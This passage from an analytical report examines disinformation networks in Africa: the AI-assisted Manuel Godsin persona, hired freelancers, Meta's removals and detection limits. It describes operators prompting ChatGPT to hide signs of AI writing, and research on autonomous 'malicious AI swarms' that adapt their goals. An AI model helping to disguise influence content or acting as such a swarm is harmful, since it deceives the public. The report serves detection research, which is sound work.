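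The 2025 decision therefore did not end Meta's fact-checking in Kenya, where PesaCheck works. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) still lists PesaCheck among Kenyan fact-checkers backed by newsrooms, civil society and large technology platforms, but it does not name the platforms or give amounts. The risk to PesaCheck is that Meta will extend the Latin American plan to Africa.

The American results suggest what might follow. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found Community Notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. The figure for X's equivalent system was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both may be true, because volunteers seem to correct different posts from those professionals choose.

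Code for Africa published its Godsin investigation in March 2026 and a joint study with Graphika in August, but it is unclear whether the foreign aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 have reduced the number of networks it investigates. CIPESA argues that platforms have shifted moderation work onto users and civil society, often without paying for it. The American journalism institute Poynter (2025) describes African fact-checkers as part journalists and part moderators.

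### Objections to close cooperation

Platform money could make investigators reluctant to criticise the platform or lead them to choose subjects that suit it. Yet refusing it would leave Code for Africa doing unpaid work for one of the world's richest companies, which is CIPESA's complaint. Disclosure helps if it comes in time. On 7 August 2023, The Intercept added a note disclosing that Reset received money from Luminate, an organisation founded by Pierre and Pam Omidyar. Pierre Omidyar also founded The Intercept. This link doesn't make Reset's findings wrong, but The Intercept should have disclosed it from the start.

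A reader in Bamako might also reasonably ask whether researchers funded by the French or German government look as hard for French operations as for Russian ones. Platforms have acted against both. In December 2020, Facebook removed 84 accounts, six Pages and nine groups belonging to a French network that spread anti-Russian messages in Mali, according to DFRLab. Readers can check published evidence regardless of who funded it, but the objection still has some force because they cannot check operations that nobody looked for.

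Investigators also make mistakes. In its 2024 study, DFRLab suggested that the misspelling "maghrébiens" in a Page's name might be a deliberate attempt to avoid removal, although an accident seems at least as likely. Platforms can catch such mistakes by checking findings against their own data before they act, but Facebook's apparent mistake in Uganda shows that this safeguard can fail.

The most serious worry is that removals silence people who mean what they write. Stéphane Akoa, a political scientist in Yaoundé, told The Intercept that anti-French feeling in Cameroon is very strong and many Cameroonians will gladly repeat anything critical of France. Facebook's policy also allows it to remove authentic accounts that take part directly in a deceptive network. Their owners can still express the same opinions elsewhere, but they lose their followers and all their posts.

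The Ugandan government's retaliation silenced far more people than the removal did. The government has blocked Facebook for more than five years, and an estimated 7 to 10 million people in the country relied on the platform, according to CIPESA. The government confirmed the ban again in March 2026. CIPESA mentions signs in June that access was returning, though the article it cites for this dates from March. Investigators should take the risk of such a block seriously when they report a government's network. But if platforms ignored these networks for fear of being blocked, any government willing to threaten a block could run fake accounts without interference.

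## Since 2024: AI-made content, hired local operators and who detects them

Many of the clues that exposed the Ugandan and Sudanese networks in 2021 were mistakes, such as identical posts and clumsy translations. Operators can now avoid some of these mistakes by having AI write their articles and comments, and others by hiring local people who already have real accounts. Code for Africa's best-documented investigation of AI-made political content concerns Manuel Godsin, an invented analyst whose articles appeared in African newspapers. Meta, OpenAI and Code for Africa have each described their part in that case, so it is possible to tell who found what.

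### Who exposed Manuel Godsin

The Godsin byline is older than the Facebook network that promoted it. According to Vanguard, South Africa's Sunday Independent ran a Godsin article in September 2024 that echoed Russian accusations against Bancroft, a US-linked private military company. Meta dates the start of the Facebook operation to August 2025 and removed the network in the last quarter of that year. The operators may have had earlier Pages, because OpenAI found references to others, aimed at Zambia and Namibia, that were already gone.

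The first public sign of trouble came on 3 October 2025, when one of the publishers, the Sunday Independent, retracted a Godsin article about secret American aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. In *For The Record*, the newspaper's editor, Dlamini (2025), acknowledged that the article contained disinformation and apologised to SpaceX, whose Starlink terminals featured in the story. By then, a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had made a video about the story, and users had shared the video on a large Nigerian forum.

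Roper wrote in Vanguard that OpenAI first uncovered the campaign. OpenAI does seem to have been the first to find the use of ChatGPT, but a journalist probably exposed the Godsin persona earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cites an earlier online report that no such person existed, and links to an article in the newsletter Africa Confidential. Neither Meta nor OpenAI mentions any role for Code for Africa, whose analysts published in March 2026, at least two and a half months after Meta removed the Pages.

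OpenAI could see what the user asked ChatGPT to do, which newspapers and outside analysts could not. The user asked for text in the style of a human journalist and sometimes told the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. On one Ghanaian news site, somebody had deleted the dashes from a finished article, leaving garbled sentences. The user also tried Google's Gemini for images. "Kenya Watchtower", one of the Pages that carried the material, had originally been called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Outsiders could have found the old name too, since Facebook displays a Page's former names.

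The operation did badly on Facebook. Meta counted about 30,000 followers across all 29 Pages and around $7,000 in ad spending. OpenAI found one Page with some 3,000 followers and three new ones with almost none. OpenAI judged that the operation had more success with mainstream news websites, which Code for Africa investigated. Code for Africa's analysts found at least nine Godsin articles on MSN, Microsoft's news portal, all supplied by Independent Media. They also noted that 13 of the 27 websites that published him had come up in earlier investigations of foreign influence. The South African had labelled its Godsin article as partner content, and its statement after the investigation referred to "paid content", so someone probably paid for at least one placement.

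A fake writer could evidently get into Independent Media's newspapers without AI. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Code for Africa reported on "Jamie Roz", a fake journalist whose articles had appeared 75 times across the publisher's titles. Godsin's appeared 77 times across all 27 sites. The comparison is imperfect because Roz defended the business interests of Independent Media's parent company, which gave the publisher a reason to print him. ChatGPT made Godsin's articles easier to produce, but editors still had to accept them.

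### Other AI cases

Much of the other evidence of AI-made political content in Africa comes from AI companies and from investigators outside Code for Africa. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write articles and short comments supporting Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, during the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI linked them to a commercial company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found AI-generated posts aimed at French speakers in Africa and linked them to African Initiative, the Moscow agency whose stories Godsin's articles had followed. AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that OpenAI later banned Russian accounts that had made similar material, but does not say that VIGINUM's work prompted the ban.

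The closest case to a removal based on a civil society finding dates from July 2026. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) reported on invoices that it considers evidence of Russian use of Western AI tools in the Central African Republic. It wrote that OpenAI had suspended the accounts, and that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had confirmed receiving the information and was investigating. The removal is self-reported and concerns accounts with an AI company, not a social media platform. It does show that investigators can now approach AI companies as well as social media platforms. Banning a ChatGPT account does not remove content already published, but it may reveal who wrote it.

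Code for Africa openly seeks account removals. In February 2026 it advertised three part-time fellowships, run jointly with Norway's foreign ministry, for researchers who monitor Facebook, Telegram, WhatsApp and X. Code for Africa's *Do you want to strengthen information integrity in South Africa?* (2026) describes the joint project's purpose as "detecting, disrupting, and deplatforming malign actors" in southern Africa. That statement of intent names no account that a platform has closed as a result.

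### Real people with real accounts

Meta's report of December 2025 describes two African networks that relied on hired local people. In the larger one, freelancers in eight countries, including Mali, Nigeria and South Africa, ran Pages that posed as local news outlets. Some of the freelancers advertised their services on Upwork, a freelancing website. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages, more than twenty times as many as followed those in the Godsin network. Meta believes the freelancers were probably working for people in Russia, mostly without knowing it.

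The second network was much smaller, with ten Facebook accounts, two Pages and nine Instagram accounts. A freelancer in Cameroon ran two French-language news brands, Allô Afrique and Derniere Minute, probably for employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Some of the brands' videos featured RT staff without mentioning the connection. Meta thinks the freelancer, who owned a digital communications agency, may have known who the client was.

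Russia has used local people before, as in the Sudanese network of 2021, but many of that network's profiles were fake. A freelancer's profile has a real name and photograph, years of ordinary posts and friends who know the owner, so a reverse image search would find nothing wrong with it. The freelancer also writes like a local, and may sincerely agree with the message or just regard it as another advertising job. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires a false identity, so taking money to promote a foreign government's views does not in itself qualify.

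In the larger case, the false identity was mainly that of the Pages, which claimed to be independent local media. The freelancers also ran political ads without declaring them and disguised sensitive words with spellings such as "fr@nce" and "4ng0la". When Meta removed their Pages, they often used fake accounts to build similar ones. In explaining why the freelancers broke the rule, Meta stressed the evasion of ad checks and these later fake accounts. It would have been much harder to decide whether a freelancer who stopped after the first removal had broken the rule.

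Removing freelancers also achieves less. Meta found that the people behind these campaigns quickly replaced social media managers who lost their accounts. The freelancers, meanwhile, may lose accounts that provide an honest income. Meta published the cases partly to warn freelancers to check who they are working for. In the same report, it changed its rules to help Pages and groups stay up if an operation had targeted or co-opted them without their involvement.

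Local knowledge is useful because the important evidence is often outside Facebook. Meta thought the freelancers received central instructions through channels it could not see. A journalist in Cotonou or Bamako can check whether a supposed newspaper has an office or reporters, ask a freelancer who placed the order, and find out whether other freelancers received the same offer. Code for Africa is reasonably well placed to do this because it has staff and contacts in many of these countries, although Meta does not mention anyone having done so in either case.

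### Who gets credit for the African cases

Meta's three reports from December 2025 onwards describe nine networks with African targets.

| Meta report | Network removed | African targets | How Meta explains the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Freelancers, probably for people in Russia: 67 accounts, 70 Pages, 2 groups | Many sub-Saharan countries | Internal investigation, with help from VIGINUM's reporting |
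| December 2025 | Cameroon-based freelancer, probably for RT employees: 10 accounts, 2 Pages, 9 Instagram accounts | Many sub-Saharan countries | Internal investigation |
| First half of 2026 | Russian network that shared articles by invented experts: 37 accounts, 29 Pages | Angola, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and others | No explanation |
| First half of 2026 | Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator: 52 accounts, 134 Pages, 35 Instagram accounts | Several countries | No explanation |
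| Second half of 2026 | ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, and a PR firm: 69 accounts, 58 Pages, 3 groups, 14 Instagram accounts | Several countries | Credit to the think tank GLOBSEC for first reporting a front aimed at Moldova |
| Second half of 2026 | Freelancers in France and Spain, probably for Russians: 8 accounts, 24 Pages, 6 Instagram accounts | Mali, Chad, Senegal and four others | No explanation |
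| Second half of 2026 | Israeli influence-for-hire operation: 215 accounts, 4 Pages, 1,044 Instagram accounts | Togo, Gabon, Angola | Meta's own investigation |
| Second half of 2026 | Iranian network: 23 accounts, 13 Pages, 1 group, 11 Instagram accounts | Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Sudan | No explanation |
| Second half of 2026 | Russian network, some of whose members may have had ties to the Internet Research Agency: 16 accounts, 24 Pages, 1 group | Libya, Central African Republic | No explanation |

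VIGINUM and GLOBSEC, both European, are the only outside bodies credited by name. GLOBSEC's contribution concerned a fake research institute in Moldova, so VIGINUM, a French government agency, is the only one credited for work on an African operation. According to Meta, VIGINUM did not supply the original lead, but Meta's analysis "benefited from" the agency's reporting. In the Godsin case, Meta links to All Eyes on Wagner's work on Russian payments for articles in African media as background, not as the source of the investigation.

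None of the nine entries mentions Code for Africa. This is stronger evidence than its absence from Meta's earlier reports, because Meta wrote in the first report of 2026 that it aims to report comprehensively on the CIB networks it disrupts. If Meta removed a whole network in late 2025 because of Code for Africa, that network should appear in that report. But Meta doesn't explain how it found five of the nine networks, and a tip from Code for Africa or anyone else could have started any of those investigations.

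The same report's section "Partnering to Counter CIB Networks" shows what Meta currently expects from outsiders. It says Meta exchanges leads with other technology companies, with OpenAI's investigation of the Godsin network as the example, and independently investigates leads from governments and other external partners before acting. For researchers, however, the section mainly describes the access Meta gives them to an archive of content from networks it has already removed. It names no civil society organisation. Researchers can learn a lot from such an archive, but they get access only after Meta has removed the networks, so their findings can't prompt those removals.

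Meta does credit companies that help it. It wrote in its next report that it had found a Russian network behind a fabricated think tank, the "International Burke Institute", after OpenAI shared information. The network mainly targeted France. OpenAI can give Meta the prompts used to generate a post and details of the account used to enter them. Code for Africa has no such data. Its advantage would be local evidence, such as the name of the person who paid a Cameroonian freelancer.

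TikTok's and X's removals are harder to assess. TikTok removed 129 West African accounts in March 2025, and Code for Africa is not known to have claimed a part in that removal. Several networks that Meta found also used other platforms. Allô Afrique, Derniere Minute and the Israeli operation were on TikTok and X, and the Iranian operation was on X. Meta does not say whether either company acted against them. X's disclosures of total suspensions do not show whether it did, so a network that Meta has exposed in detail may still be running on X without anyone outside the company knowing why.

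### Does AI make networks harder to detect?

Meta has maintained since 2025 that AI has not made influence operations much better at escaping detection. It says this is because it relies largely on behavioural and technical signals, which don't depend on what an account writes. Accounts that log in through the same servers or create Pages in a suspicious sequence look much the same to Meta whether a person or a model wrote their posts. Every network in its second report of 2026 used AI in some form, and Meta still found them. Meta expects this advantage to last for a while, but seems to think it probably won't last indefinitely, since it describes AI agents that plan and adapt on their own as a qualitative shift.

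This argument is plausible for signals that only Meta can see, but Meta's evidence includes only the networks it caught. Some of the evidence in the African cases was textual. Meta concluded that the freelancers shared a client partly because they ran the same or slightly altered ads, often within two days, with the same odd spellings. AI could easily write a different ad for each of them. Meta would still have payment records and login data, but it might learn less from them than usual because the freelancers were separate people in separate countries.

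Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues are more worried in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that maintain identities over time, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue a common goal with some independence. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect a mixture first, in which AI supplies translations and many variations of a message while people supply local knowledge, accounts and credibility. The freelancers in Meta's cases already play that human role.

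Their four-level scale helps show how advanced the known cases are. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate content, as with Godsin. At the second, people direct a set of distinct personas. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise their own intermediate goals. The Israeli operation in Togo, Gabon and Angola probably belongs on the second level. It used AI to produce comments that fitted the posts they appeared under, which is more than repeating a slogan, but Meta does not report that the system learned from the results.

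Schroeder and colleagues describe a "double asymmetry" in African languages. Models have less data for many of these languages than for English and perform worse in them, which makes it harder to run a convincing automated campaign. The same shortage of data also weakens automated moderation and the detection of coordinated accounts. Attackers can get around poor model performance by writing in French or English, mixing languages or paying a local speaker to correct the text, but detection systems have to handle whatever language people use. One of the main evaluations behind this argument dates from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap, though that would also help attackers.

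The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Accounts that share a device are equally suspicious whether they post in Hausa or English, so the language gap hardly affects Meta's best evidence. The gap matters more when someone has to understand a network's posts. Meta's investigators now use language models to quickly understand what a Page is about, and a model that misreads coded Amharic could lead them to dismiss a Page that deserved a closer look.

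AI-made content is a bigger problem for outside investigators. iLAB's published tests look for identical text and near-simultaneous posts, and a system that varies the wording and timing of each message would defeat both. CrowdTangle's closure had already made the timing test difficult. Identity checks should stay useful for longer. Code for Africa caught Godsin by asking a university about his degree and looking for his books, and better writing would not have helped him pass those checks. Schroeder and colleagues recommend examining whether a persona's photographs, biography and other details are consistent, instead of concentrating on similar text or posting frequency.

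If Meta is right, the main work left for groups like Code for Africa is outside Meta's platforms. They can find out who pays freelancers, investigate newspapers that publish invented experts and trace the websites that survive a removal. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, local analysts also have to help with detection on the platforms, by recognising coded insults and personas that a local reader would find odd. They would also have to follow stories offline, because a false story can pass from Facebook to a radio talk show, where a label or a network removal no longer affects it. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025.

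Some of this work is dangerous. Schroeder and colleagues cite research from Mali and Ethiopia in which fact-checkers avoided sensitive political claims because they were under pressure and had poor access to reliable sources. In a survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% reported concerns about censorship or censored themselves. Local journalists and fact-checkers may therefore be the least free to report a government's fake accounts, although they are the best able to recognise them. Code for Africa can reduce the risk by having colleagues abroad publish the findings, but someone in the country usually still has to gather the evidence.
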